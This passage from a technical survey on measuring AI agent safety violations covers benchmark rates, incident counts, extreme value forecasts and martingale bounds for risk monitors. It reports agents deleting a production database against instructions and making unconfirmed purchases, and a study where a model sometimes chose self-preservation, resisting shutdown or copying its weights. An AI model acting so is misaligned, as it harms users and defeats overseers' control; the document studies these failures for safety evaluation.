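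The strict rates for the first five models are too uncertain to rank them. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling whole scenarios, which keeps the five repetitions of each together. GPT-5.5's interval is almost twice as wide as 515 independent pairs would give. The widths of the seven intervals imply a within-scenario correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, similar to what other researchers found for task success. That supports 0.5 as a first guess for violations too, at least for fairly common ones. The correlation also weakens the evidence for some small rates. GPT-5.5's 1.0%, for example, is five runs, which could all come from one scenario.

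Llama-3.1-8B's rate looks better than Qwen3.5-4B's in the last version only because Llama did less. It made no meaningful progress in half of its runs and finished the task in just 28.5%, and nearly nine in ten of those completions were unsafe. Shen and colleagues keep all runs in the denominator because an agent that blocks or fails most tasks could otherwise appear safe. Almost no run broke the rule without finishing the task, so counting only completed tasks missed very few violations here, unlike in the study of skills.

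Each SCARBench scenario has a long history, but the agent gets at most five model calls and faces only one sensitive action, so 12.4% is closer to the risk at a single safety-critical opportunity than to the risk of a long episode. If ten such opportunities in one conversation each had a 12.4% hazard, the chance of at least one violation would be 73%. But SCARBench can't establish that the hazard stays constant, because it has only one long setting and no scenario includes a second opportunity. The 12.4% is also an average, so it can't serve as the minimum hazard in the researchers' lower bound.

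Restoring the specific rule helped much more than a general reminder. For Qwen3.5-4B, a reminder that left the model to find the rule lowered unsafe completions only from 31.1% to 28.0%. When a second model found the rule and added it to the request, the rate fell to 4.3%. Adding a program that checked actions before they ran lowered it to 1.9%. With both measures, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs. If we count each scenario once instead of counting every run, the true rate on new scenarios of the same kind could still be as high as 2.9%.

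Restating a rule doesn't always make an agent comply, however. When the program in Zhao and colleagues' experiment blocked an action in ScienceWorld, it displayed the exact rule that applied. The agent complied within two further attempts in only 60 of 171 cases, compared with 52 of 59 in WebShop, a simulated online store.

### Compliance at different points in a conversation

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) measured how well twelve models complied with eight formatting rules, such as "never use bullet points", at different points in a conversation. The models worked through a simulated software fault and read the rules at turn 2. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a long report, and a program checked the report against the rules. Most results for a given model and conversation length come from 30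 runs.

| Model | Reports breaking a rule at turn 5 | At turn 16 | At turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 27% | 77% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 7% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 120B | 90% | 57% | 40% |

These figures are step rates, not hazards, because they include models that had already broken the rule. A model that used bullet points at turn 8 was still included in the turn 25 figure, when it could see its earlier bullet points. Gamage acknowledges that it may have been copying them rather than forgetting the rule. Separating these explanations would require counting only first violations or removing earlier violations from the history.

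Whether a model keeps following a rule seems to depend at least as much on the particular rule as on whether it forbids or requires something. Gamage concludes that as conversations get longer, models follow prohibitions less often but continue to follow requirements. Mistral's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, while it included a required incident number every time. However, the final request called for a detailed, structured report, which encourages bullet points. At turn 25, Mistral still obeyed a ban on the word "however" in every report and a ban on the first person in 97% of them. Qwen 3.5 left out a required closing tag in more than half of its reports at every conversation length.

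The amount of text in the conversation predicted failures, and the number of turns added nothing once the analysis accounted for it. A tester who uses these results to choose a safe session length should therefore measure length in tokens. Nobody has yet tested whether compliance with safety rules declines as fast as compliance with these formatting rules, which Gamage chose because a program can check them and because safety training doesn't cover them.

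### Finding the step that broke the rule

Estimating a hazard curve requires finding the first violation in each trajectory. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can do this. Its 596 trajectories average 24 steps. Most are synthetic, and none involves an attacker. To make an unsafe trajectory, the researchers planted in a safe one between one and three faults, such as a money transfer without the necessary confirmation. They chose how many trajectories would be unsafe, so the benchmark does not measure any agent's violation rate.

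Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an F1 score of 80 out of 100 at telling safe trajectories from unsafe ones, compared with 91 for trained people. F1 falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The model scored 59 at locating the risky steps, and the people scored 90. When the model also had to name the right kind of fault from five categories, it scored 46 and the people scored 82.

Even the score of 59 is generous. An answer counts as correct if it falls within three steps of the true one, which is a seven-step window in trajectories that average 24 steps. The researchers also kept only trajectories that all three human reviewers had accepted, which removed the most disputable cases, so real logs would probably be harder.

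Errors of this size would distort a hazard curve. If the judge misses an unapproved deletion at step 8 and flags another at step 20, the hazard appears to rise later than it did. Live monitoring seems even harder. The researchers cut unsafe trajectories off just after the first risky action and mixed them with an equal number of safe partial trajectories. The best model scored 64 on this mix.

### What each rate covers

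The table gives the length, size and judge of each study. For Rabanser and colleagues, the length is a time limit.

| Study | Length of a run | Number of runs | Denominator | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Up to 5 minutes (τ-bench) or 10 (GAIA) | 26 and 165 tasks, five runs each per model | All runs | GPT-4o |
| Shen and colleagues | Up to five model calls, after a conversation | 515 per model and version | All runs | Programs |
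| Gamage | 5 to 25 turns | About 30 per model, length and version | Final reports | Text matching |
| Zhao and colleagues, ScienceWorld | About 11 actions, or 31 with blocking | 20 episodes | All episodes | The blocking program |
| Zhang and colleagues | Multi-step tasks | 316 harmful requests per model | Runs on harmful requests | Each benchmark's safety criteria |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 steps on average | 596 trajectories | None, since the researchers planted faults | Tests judges against human labels |

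None of these studies reports a violation rate for episodes of hundreds of actions. Anyone estimating the risk for a 500-step inbox job has to extrapolate from much shorter runs, or from long conversations that end in a short task. The rates also can't be pooled, because they measure different things, such as skipped backups (12%) and formatting errors (83%).

### Incidents without a denominator

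Agents also violate constraints outside benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues cite two reported incidents. The software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They argue that tests like theirs could have identified both weaknesses before release. That depends on how often the violations occur, because a test of 130 episodes would usually miss one that occurs in 1 episode out of 1,000.

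Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. The rate depends on how many episodes the agents ran. It would be about one in 500 for 10,000 episodes, but about one in five million for 100 million. The count is also a minimum, because it includes only violations that someone noticed and OpenAI decided to publish. Most of the cases date from May or June. The agents may have behaved worse in those months, but OpenAI may also have run more of them then or searched those logs more thoroughly.

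An incident proves that the agent can violate a constraint with the permissions it had. A tester can recreate the situation and run it a few hundred times to estimate how often the agent violates the constraint there. To estimate the rate in deployment, the tester would also need to know how often users put the agent in that situation.

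## Forecasting the worst step with extreme value theory

If an agent completes 1,000 test episodes without an unapproved deletion, the upper confidence bound on its violation probability is 0.3%, no matter how close it came to making such a deletion. Risk scores record these near misses, but a tester can use them to tighten the bound only by making an assumption about how quickly scores become rarer as they get higher. Extreme value theory supplies such an assumption. Hydrologists use it to estimate how often a river will rise above its highest recorded level.

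### Two formulas for the highest scores

Let M be the highest of many independent scores from one distribution. If the distribution of M, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed form as the number of scores grows, that form is a *generalized extreme value distribution*:

P(M ≤ x) ≈ exp(−[1 + ξ(x − b)/a]^(−1/ξ)).

Here b sets the location, a the spread and ξ the shape. Köhler, Heckens and Guhr (2026), in *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems*, describe two ways to estimate the shape from data. In the *block maxima* method, the analyst divides a record into blocks, such as years, and fits this formula to the highest value in each block. In the *peaks over threshold* method, the analyst keeps every value above a high threshold u and fits a *generalized Pareto distribution* to the excesses:

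P(score > u + y, given that score > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ is the scale of the excesses, and ξ is the same shape parameter as in the first formula. Peaks over threshold often uses the data better, because a block with three extreme values contributes all three.

The shape ξ affects extrapolation the most. At ξ = 0 the Pareto formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so each additional σ of distance above u divides the chance by about 2.7. If ξ is positive, the chance falls more slowly, like a power of the distance, so scores far beyond any in the test remain plausible. If ξ is negative, scores cannot exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

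### What 1,000 clean episodes imply

Suppose a violation begins at a score of 10, and a tester records the highest score in each of 1,000 clean episodes. The highest score exceeds 5 in 50 of them, and the fitted scale σ is 1. If the fitted shape is ξ, the estimated probability that an episode contains a violation is 5% × (1 + 5ξ)^(−1/ξ).

| Shape ξ | Chance of passing 10, given a score above 5 | Episode violation probability |
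|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.67% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.1% | 1 in 640 |

Fifty excesses are too few to determine which row is right. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the standard error of the fitted shape as about (1 + ξ)/√n for n excesses, which is 0.14 here.

If the fitted shape is 0, the best estimate is about 0.03%. The usual large-sample approximation, which allows for sampling error in the shape, the scale and the number of excesses, gives an upper confidence bound of about 0.28%, barely below the 0.30% from counting clean episodes. A tester who knew that the shape was exactly 0 could lower the bound to 0.11%. So in this example, nearly all of the improvement comes from an assumption about the shape rather than from the scores.

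A lower threshold would provide more excesses, but the Pareto formula may not fit them, a trade-off that *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) describes.

### Clusters of high scores

Both formulas start from independent scores, and the steps of an episode are not independent. The theory extends to many *stationary* processes, meaning those that behave the same way, statistically, at every step. Over T steps of such a process,

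P(highest score ≤ x) ≈ P(score at one step ≤ x)^(θT).

The number θ is the extremal index. The maximum over T dependent steps behaves like the maximum over θT independent ones, and θ is roughly one over the mean cluster size. In the earlier example with bursts of ten, 500 steps carry about the same risk as 50 independent ones.

Köhler and colleagues state two *mixing conditions*, which statisticians call D and D′. Condition D requires that, as the gap between two groups of steps grows, the chance that both stay below a high threshold approaches the product of their separate chances. If D holds, dependence between steps changes how often extremes occur but does not change the shape ξ.

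Condition D′ rules out clustering at short range. Write X(t) for the score at step t, and let the threshold u rise with the length n of the record. The condition requires that

n × [P(X(1) > u and X(2) > u) + … + P(X(1) > u and X(n/k) > u)]

goes to zero as n and then k grow. If both conditions hold, θ is 1 and the dependence makes no difference in the limit.

Agents will often fail D′, since an agent that nearly deletes one message may nearly delete the next. Failing D is more serious, because the formula with θ then doesn't apply to the pooled episodes. This happens if an agent misreads the rule at step 1 and is still at risk at step 500, since no gap is long enough to make its steps independent.

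To estimate θ, an analyst has to decide which high scores belong to the same cluster. *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles* (Healy, Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues, 2026) uses *runs declustering* on simulated rainfall, putting two high values in the same cluster if fewer than three days below the threshold separate them. The clusters average 1.686 days, so θ is about 0.59.

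Suppose an agent's score passes the threshold at steps 12, 13, 15, 80, 81 and 200. With the same rule, these six steps form three clusters, so the estimate of θ is 3/6, or 0.5.

The *intervals estimator* avoids the choice of a run length by using the gaps between high scores. In its basic form,

θ ≈ 2 × (average gap)² / (average squared gap).

If high scores occur independently, this ratio is about 1. Clustering creates many short gaps and a few very long ones, and the long gaps raise the average squared gap, which lowers the estimate. For the six steps above, the ratio is 0.77 rather than 0.5. Six high scores are too few to choose between these values, but the choice matters because the estimated episode risk is proportional to θ when violations are rare.

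### One maximum per episode

A tester can avoid estimating θ by recording only the highest score in each episode, as in the example with 1,000 episodes. If the episodes are independent, so are their maxima, however strongly the steps within an episode depend on each other. The scores don't have to be stationary within an episode either. The tester only needs to draw every episode the same way and assume that the generalized Pareto formula fits the largest maxima.

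Cheng, Peng and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes*, make the same case for floods. An engineer who wants to know the largest flood in the next 25 or 50 years needs the maximum over a fixed period, so block maxima suit the question. A short river record contains few separate blocks, so Cheng and colleagues let the blocks overlap and correct for the resulting dependence. Someone testing an agent can usually run more episodes instead.

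However, maxima from 100-step episodes don't give the risk over 500 steps. A tester could treat the longer episode as five independent short ones, but that again assumes stationarity and independence. If the agent tends to forget the rule after 300 steps, the forecast would be far too low.

### Correcting a per-step limit for clustering

The extremal index helps convert a limit on the chance of a breach over a whole period into a limit for each step. Ye and Tang (2026), in *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances*, do this for automatic controllers. One of their controllers plans 12 steps ahead to keep a simulated chemical reactor below a temperature limit despite random disturbances, some very large, that keep pushing the temperature up. A common approach is to leave enough margin that the chance of a breach is at most ε at each step, but the chance of a breach somewhere in the 12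 steps can then be much higher than ε.

With an extremal index of θ, the chance of no breach in N steps is about e^(−θNε). To bring the chance of at least one breach over the whole horizon down to ε, Ye and Tang replace the per-step limit with

ε* = −ln(1 − ε) / (θN).

For the reactor, ε was 0.1% and the estimate of θ was 0.92, which gave a per-step limit of 0.0091%. The chance that the prediction error exceeded its safety margin at least once in 12 steps fell from 1.20% to 0.15%, close to the target. Accounting for clustering contributed little to this reduction, because spreading the risk over 12 steps and treating them as independent would have given almost the same limit, 0.0083%.

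Clustering was stronger in the other simulation, in which a wheeled robot steered past an obstacle. There θ was 0.248, and the per-step limit was 0.034%, four times what it would be if the steps were independent. The limit is looser with clustering because several breaches in a row count as one incident. With the new limit, the share of runs in which the robot came too close to the obstacle fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. That is a fall from nine runs to eight out of 300, which could easily be chance. Both percentages are far above 0.1%, partly because the limit covers 12 planned steps rather than a complete run, and partly because the controller estimates the tail again from a small sample at every step.

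By the same formula, an agent with a 1% risk allowance over 500 steps and a θ of 0.1 could violate the constraint on 0.02% of steps, ten times the rate allowed if steps were independent. But the derivation assumes a stationary process, and Ye and Tang note that their controllers only approximately meet this assumption, since the prediction error starts at zero and takes a few steps to settle.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

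The best-known use of extreme value theory on language models concerns separate queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict how a model that had behaved well on a few hundred queries would behave on the worst of tens of thousands.

The risk score starts from the *elicitation probability*, p, which is the chance that a response to a given query shows the unwanted behavior. One query might produce harmful instructions once in a million attempts and another once in a thousand. A tester who sampled one response to each would probably see only refusals, even though p is a thousand times higher for the second query.

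They convert p to the score

ψ = −log(−log p),

which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. For high scores, they assume that the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is a straight-line function of ψ. This is the case ξ = 0. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set by ordinary least squares and extend it to rarer queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−3). As the number of queries grows tenfold, −log p halves. If the straight line continues, −log p halves again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is then 10^(−1.5), or about 3%, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and 10^(−0.75), or about 18%, for the worst of 100,000.

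Jones and colleagues argue for a straight line partly by analogy. The logarithm of a model's loss falls predictably as training continues, and they suggest that searching through more queries resembles further training. The main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

They forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

- *Worst-query risk* is the largest elicitation probability among the n queries.
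- *Behavior frequency* is the share of queries with an elicitation probability above a chosen level, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one response shows the behavior when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk is the closest to an episode violation probability, with queries in place of steps.

The main experiments used 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The measured quantity was the probability of one particular harmful answer, or of a keyword in it, because this can be computed directly from the model's output probabilities. The test sets had 100 to 1,000 queries. The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of using only the highest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of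 1 is a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency, from 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer can't tell beforehand which forecasts will be off by more than a factor of ten.

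For safety, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. The straight line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, while the log-normal baseline did so in 72%. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, attribute the line's lower rate partly to how the method ranks scores. On average, the highest test score is more extreme than its rank implies, so a line through the top ten points tends to forecast too high even when the tail is perfectly straight.

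In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses to each query to estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces useful instructions for causing harm. In some cases, no test query reached a probability of 50%, but a deployment query did. They correctly predicted this in 75% of those cases.

### Power-seeking answers

Jones and colleagues also forecast choices that suggest misaligned aims. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medicine. Under each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions about seeking power, preserving itself or copying its weights or other important information elsewhere. For example, it had to choose whether to resist a temporary shutdown. The elicitation probability is the chance that the model chooses the misaligned option, and they forecast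 it for the system prompt that makes it highest.

On single questions, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. Forecasts matter most when no system prompt in the test set has pushed the probability above 50%. In those cases, the average error was 0.14 for the forecast and 0.18 for the baseline. When the score combined ten questions about the same trait, the baseline was slightly better, with an error of 0.06 compared with 0.07 for the forecast.

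The straight line predicted how many system prompts would push the model past 50% with an average error of about one order of magnitude, compared with about four for the baseline. But Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model would do in more open-ended situations.

### From queries to steps

All these forecasts concern independent queries from one fixed distribution. Each query starts a new conversation, so no answer can affect a later one. The experiments therefore give no evidence about whether the earlier steps of an episode can be used to forecast the later ones.

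The method is easiest to apply to agents when a whole task takes the place of a query. A tester could run each inbox job many times, estimate its violation probability and extrapolate to the riskiest of 100,000 jobs. Schwarzer and Niekum do something similar with an agent that must reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. They score each layout by the agent's expected loss over the whole episode, so dependence between steps doesn't matter. They can calculate this loss exactly, but a tester with a real agent would need thousands of runs to measure a violation probability of one in 1,000 for a single job. For single responses, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed.

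To forecast over steps, the tester would also need to restore the agent and its environment to a saved state and resample the next action many times, which gives an elicitation probability for that step. The scores would have to be stationary, steps far apart would have to be nearly independent, and the tester would have to replace n by θT in the forecast of the worst step. For aggregate risk, each p would have to be the hazard, averaged over the episodes that have had no violation before that step. No one has yet published a test of this on an agent.

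### Too few high scores

Zhou shows that a small sample can produce a false result about the tail. Zhou used a toxicity classifier to score text from four open models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, 100 scores exceeded the threshold. Adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise the shape parameter by 0.28, a large change, and a standard goodness-of-fit test did not detect a problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

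Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 with 80% power takes at least 1,570 excesses for each model. If 5% of prompts exceed the threshold, that means about 31,400 prompts per model, which is more long agent episodes than most testers could run.

Scores with a ceiling cause a different error. The classifier's output is a probability and can't exceed 1, but the fitted shape parameters were at first between 0.9 and 1.2, which implies scores with no upper limit and an extremely heavy tail. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and used a higher threshold, the shape parameters fell to between −0.18 and 0. A tester whose monitor gives scores from 0 to 1 should make the same conversion before fitting.

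The choice of threshold can also produce a spurious difference between models. Zhou compared the models at five thresholds, and two models seemed to have different tails at only one of them. That difference depended on an unusual estimate that disappeared at neighbouring thresholds. Zhou therefore recommends reporting the fitted shape over a range of thresholds.

### Risk that changes during an episode

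An agent's scores may rise as more steps pass since the user's instructions, or jump whenever a task calls for deletions. A single Pareto distribution fitted to all steps would then average over low-risk and high-risk periods. Healy and colleagues handle the same problem in seasonal rainfall by giving each month its own threshold, set at that month's 95th percentile. For most of their questions, they also let the scale σ vary by month while keeping the shape constant.

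An evaluator could do the same with the type of action, or with the number of tokens since the user last stated the rule. The SCARBench results suggest that the number of tokens could matter a great deal. But with more categories, there are fewer high scores in each one for estimating its scale.

### Violations that give no warning

Extreme value theory forecasts the score rather than the violation itself. If the score stays low until the moment of a violation, or measures the wrong thing, even an accurate forecast of the score can miss most of the risk.

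Schwarzer and Niekum measured how much a narrow score can miss. They told a model to keep a password secret and scored each prompt by the probability that the first token of the reply was the password. They then sampled 8,064 longer replies from one of their models before any safety training. The password appeared in 388 of them, and in 170 of those it appeared only after the first token, so the score did not count it.

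Leaks that build up over several steps, like the one in *SafetyDrift*, pose the same problem for a score computed from one action at a time. A tester can check for this by provoking some violations and examining the scores just before them. If violations follow low scores about as often as high ones, the tail of the score distribution contains no useful information about them.

### A separate kind of failure

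Even a good score can mislead if the worst failures come from a kind of task the test never included. Suppose one inbox job in 2,000 contains a message that tricks the agent into clearing the folder. A test of 300 jobs has an 86% chance of including no such job. In that case, the highest scores come from ordinary jobs, and the line through them describes only how ordinary jobs go wrong.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. The cause could be a rare kind of prompt or a tail that bends upward within a single kind. Fitting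 a straight line to the highest test scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

Their remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the second from the first, and adjust the model to reduce the error. A safeguard blocks changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. On the password task, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and the model also became much less likely to reveal the password. For the agent on the grid, the squared error fell by a factor of 14, about as much as when they only trained the agent to perform better.

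This training needs examples of the rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum put trap-filled layouts and specially optimized attacks into the training data, and tested the result only on new tasks of the same kinds. If nobody has thought of the message that tricks the inbox agent, it will be missing from both the training data and the test.

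## Bounding the highest risk a trajectory reaches

Ville's inequality and related inequalities bound the probability that the highest risk score in an episode reaches a given level. Unlike forecasts from extreme value theory, they don't assume a shape for the tail of the scores, but they do require a condition on how the score changes, on average, from one step to the next. If that condition holds after every possible history, the bound also covers kinds of episodes that never came up in testing.

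### A limit at each step

Suppose a monitor's score has a 1% chance of exceeding 10 at any given step. Over 500 steps, the chance that it exceeds 10 at least once could be anything from 1% to 100%, depending on how the high scores cluster, so a limit on this chance at each step does little to bound the maximum score over the episode.

Even specialists have confused a limit that holds at each step with one that holds at all steps at once. Wu (2026), in *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares*, examines a process that keeps a fixed fraction of its previous value at each step and adds new random noise. Its typical size stays bounded, so a fixed limit can hold with 95% probability at any single step. But Wu proves that, with probability one, a draw of the noise will eventually be large enough to carry the process over the limit. Russac and colleagues had claimed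 in 2019 that a fixed limit of this kind holds at all steps at once, and Wu lists seven later papers that relied on the claim.

The usual way to cover T steps is to allow each step only 1/T of the total chance of error and apply the union bound. In Wu's setting, large noise is so rare that the limit then has to grow only like the square root of log T. Someone testing an agent can't raise the limit in the same way, because an unapproved deletion is a violation at any step. Instead, the chance of a violation at each step would have to fall by a factor of T.

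### Ville's inequality

A *supermartingale* is a random process whose expected next value, given its history, is never above its current value. If the two are always equal, it is also a *martingale*. A gambler's money is a martingale in a fair game and a supermartingale in a casino.

Let M(t) be a supermartingale that is never negative and starts at M(0). Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that for any level L above zero,

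P(M(t) reaches L at some step) ≤ M(0)/L.

Markov's inequality, a simpler result, gives the same limit for one step chosen in advance, whereas Ville's inequality gives it for all steps together, however long the process runs.

To prove it, stop the process when it first reaches L, or at step T if it hasn't reached L by then. Before the stop, each step changes the expected value by zero or less, and after the stop nothing changes. The stopped process therefore has an average of at most M(0). In every run that reached L, its value is at least L, and in every other run it is at least zero. So

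L × P(M reaches L by step T) ≤ M(0).

Dividing by L gives the inequality for T steps. The right side doesn't depend on T, so the bound also holds for an endless run.

The limit is exact for a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting everything on a fair coin. The gambler reaches $64 only by winning six times in a row, which has a probability of 1/64. The limit also requires that the process never goes below zero, because a gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and be certain to finish $1 ahead.

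The process also must be a single supermartingale. Wu traces the 2019 error to a proof that built a different process for each possible final step and treated them as one. Statisticians also use Ville's inequality to limit false alarms in monitors that test a running system at every step, as in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) and *E-valuator* (2025).

### A score that can drift upward

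An agent's risk score may rise on average as the episode goes on, for example as the user's instructions recede into the distance. Suppose the score is never negative and its expected next value, after any history, is at most c above its current value. Then

P(score reaches L within T steps) ≤ (starting value + cT)/L.

In *Making Task Abstractions Executable*, Kim, Back and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simulated robot. The argument is the same as for Ville's inequality, except that each step before the stop can raise the expected score by as much as c. The expected score at the stop is therefore at most the starting score plus cT.

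Control engineers call a function of a system's state a *barrier certificate* if it satisfies a condition like this and is at least L in every unsafe state. With a certificate, they can bound the chance of a violation anywhere in the episode by checking the condition for single steps.

Suppose the score starts at 0.01 and reaches 1 whenever a violation occurs. The table shows the upper limit on the chance of a violation.

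| Steps | No drift | Drift of 0.0001 per step | Drift of 0.001 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 11% |
| 500 | 1% | 6% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 11% | No limit |
| 10,000 | 1% | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means the formula gives more than 100%. This eventually happens with any drift above zero, even if the agent is very safe.

The union bound is the special case in which the score is 0 until the first violation and 1 from then on. The score's expected increase at each step before a violation is the conditional hazard, so c is the highest hazard after any clean history, and the bound is cT. A more informative score can give a tighter bound only if it falls when the agent recovers, for example by rereading the rule.

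Kim and colleagues' results show how loose the drift bound can be. Their robot had to pass a series of checkpoints in 120 control steps, and its score was a weighted square of its deviation from the planned path and speed. To certify that at least half of all runs would stay on course, they had to allow for position errors of 4.2 cm, just inside the tolerance of 4.3 cm. To certify at least 80%, they had to allow for 6.7 cm, so the certificate failed. Yet with either of two methods for adjusting the course, all 300 test runs succeeded, and the score never exceeded the level that, according to the bound, up to half of runs could exceed.

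Part of the gap arises because the proof discards the term for the controller's corrections, which on average bring the robot back when it is far off course. The bound includes only the new disturbance at each step. A drift bound for an agent that often corrects itself would be too high for the same reason.

### The true chance of a later violation

An ideal monitor would report the risk score R(t), the exact probability that the current episode will contain a violation, given everything that has happened up to time t. R(t) equals the episode violation probability, p, before the episode starts. It becomes 1 at the first violation, and it ends at 0 if the episode finishes without one.

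This score is a martingale, because a correct forecast already averages over everything that might happen next. Suppose R is 10% when the agent asks the user a question. There is a 90% chance of a clear answer, which would lower R to 2%, and a 10% chance of a confusing one, which would raise it to 82%. The expected value of R after the answer is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%, the same as before.

Ville's inequality then gives

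P(R reaches a at some step) ≤ p/a.

If p is 1%, the ideal score reaches 50% in at most 2% of episodes and 10% in at most 10% of episodes. Because the score is a correct probability when an alarm sounds, at least a fraction a of the episodes where an alarm at level a sounds would contain a violation. An alarm at 50% would therefore sound in at most one clean episode for every episode with a violation.

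That alarm may still give no warning. For example, two agents can each have a 1% chance of violating the constraint during an episode. Agent A visibly misreads the rule early in 2% of episodes, and half of those episodes later contain a violation. Agent B never shows any sign of trouble, but has a hazard of about 0.002% at each of 500 steps.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest R before any violation | At least 50% | 1% |
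| Episodes in which R reaches 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Violations with an earlier alarm at 50% | All | None |

Agent B's score starts at 1%, declines as fewer steps remain, and jumps to 100% if the agent deletes something. An episode with a deletion counts as one that reached 50%, so Ville's inequality holds, but the alarm sounds only after the deletion. Lowering the alarm threshold to 1% would stop all of B's episodes at the start.

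A developer can reduce this problem by computing the score after the agent proposes an action but before the action runs. The score then jumps while somebody can still block the deletion. This works only if the danger is visible in the proposed action, and a single step in a longer leak may look harmless.

Nobody can calculate R for a real agent, but the martingale property gives a simple test of any estimate of it. If finished episodes keep their final value of 0 or 1, the average score over all episodes should be the same at steps 1, 50 and 500, apart from sampling error. If the average rises from 1% to 3%, the monitor underestimated the risk at the start. A monitor can pass this test without being useful, for instance by reporting the average violation rate for every episode until it ends.

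### When each step can change the score only slightly

Azuma's inequality gives much stronger limits for a martingale that moves only a little at each step. If the change at step t is never larger than c(t), then

P(rise of at least d after T steps) ≤ exp(−d² / (2 × [c(1)² + … + c(T)²])).

Applying Ville's inequality to an exponential of the process shows that the same limit holds for a rise of d at any point in the T steps.

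Suppose a score starts at 0.01 and a tester wants an upper bound on the chance that it rises by at least 0.5 within 500 steps. Ville's inequality gives about 2%, whatever the size of the steps. If no step can change the score by more than 0.01, Azuma's inequality gives a looser bound of 8%. With a maximum change of 0.005, it gives 0.005%. But a single deletion can take the ideal risk score from almost 0 to 1, and with a maximum change of 1, Azuma's bound is above 99.9%, which is too high to be useful.

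Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, apply Azuma's inequality to agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside data and services. They give each response a distortion score from 0 to 1 for how far it departs from the correct facts and their meaning, and add up the scores over the episode. Their martingale is the expected final total, given the responses so far.

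The proof needs a limit on how much one response can change that expected total. Fan and colleagues assume that a response's influence on later distortions shrinks by at least a constant factor with each further step. A response can then change the expected total by at most 1 + α/(1 − βB), where α measures how sensitive the next responses are, β is the rate at which influence decays, and B is the number of later queries that one response can directly affect. The product βB must be below 1. Under these assumptions, the total stays within order √T of its average with high probability.

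In Fan and colleagues' main experiment, distortion totalled about 5 over ten tool calls. At 95% confidence, their theorem allows the total to exceed its average by at least 7.7 over ten calls, even if no response affects any later one. Since the total can't exceed 10, the theorem doesn't rule out any possible total at that length. It becomes informative for longer chains, but more slowly when responses influence later ones for longer. Fan and colleagues also conclude that errors don't grow exponentially, but this follows directly from their capping each step's distortion at 1.

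The experiments used chains of 10 to 60 steps, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tools that returned fixed answers. A user's inbox is less predictable, and the effects of a mass deletion don't fade after a few steps. The most serious limitation for safety testing is that the theorem concerns a sum, and one forbidden deletion adds at most 1 to it, well within the variation the theorem allows.

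### Chaining

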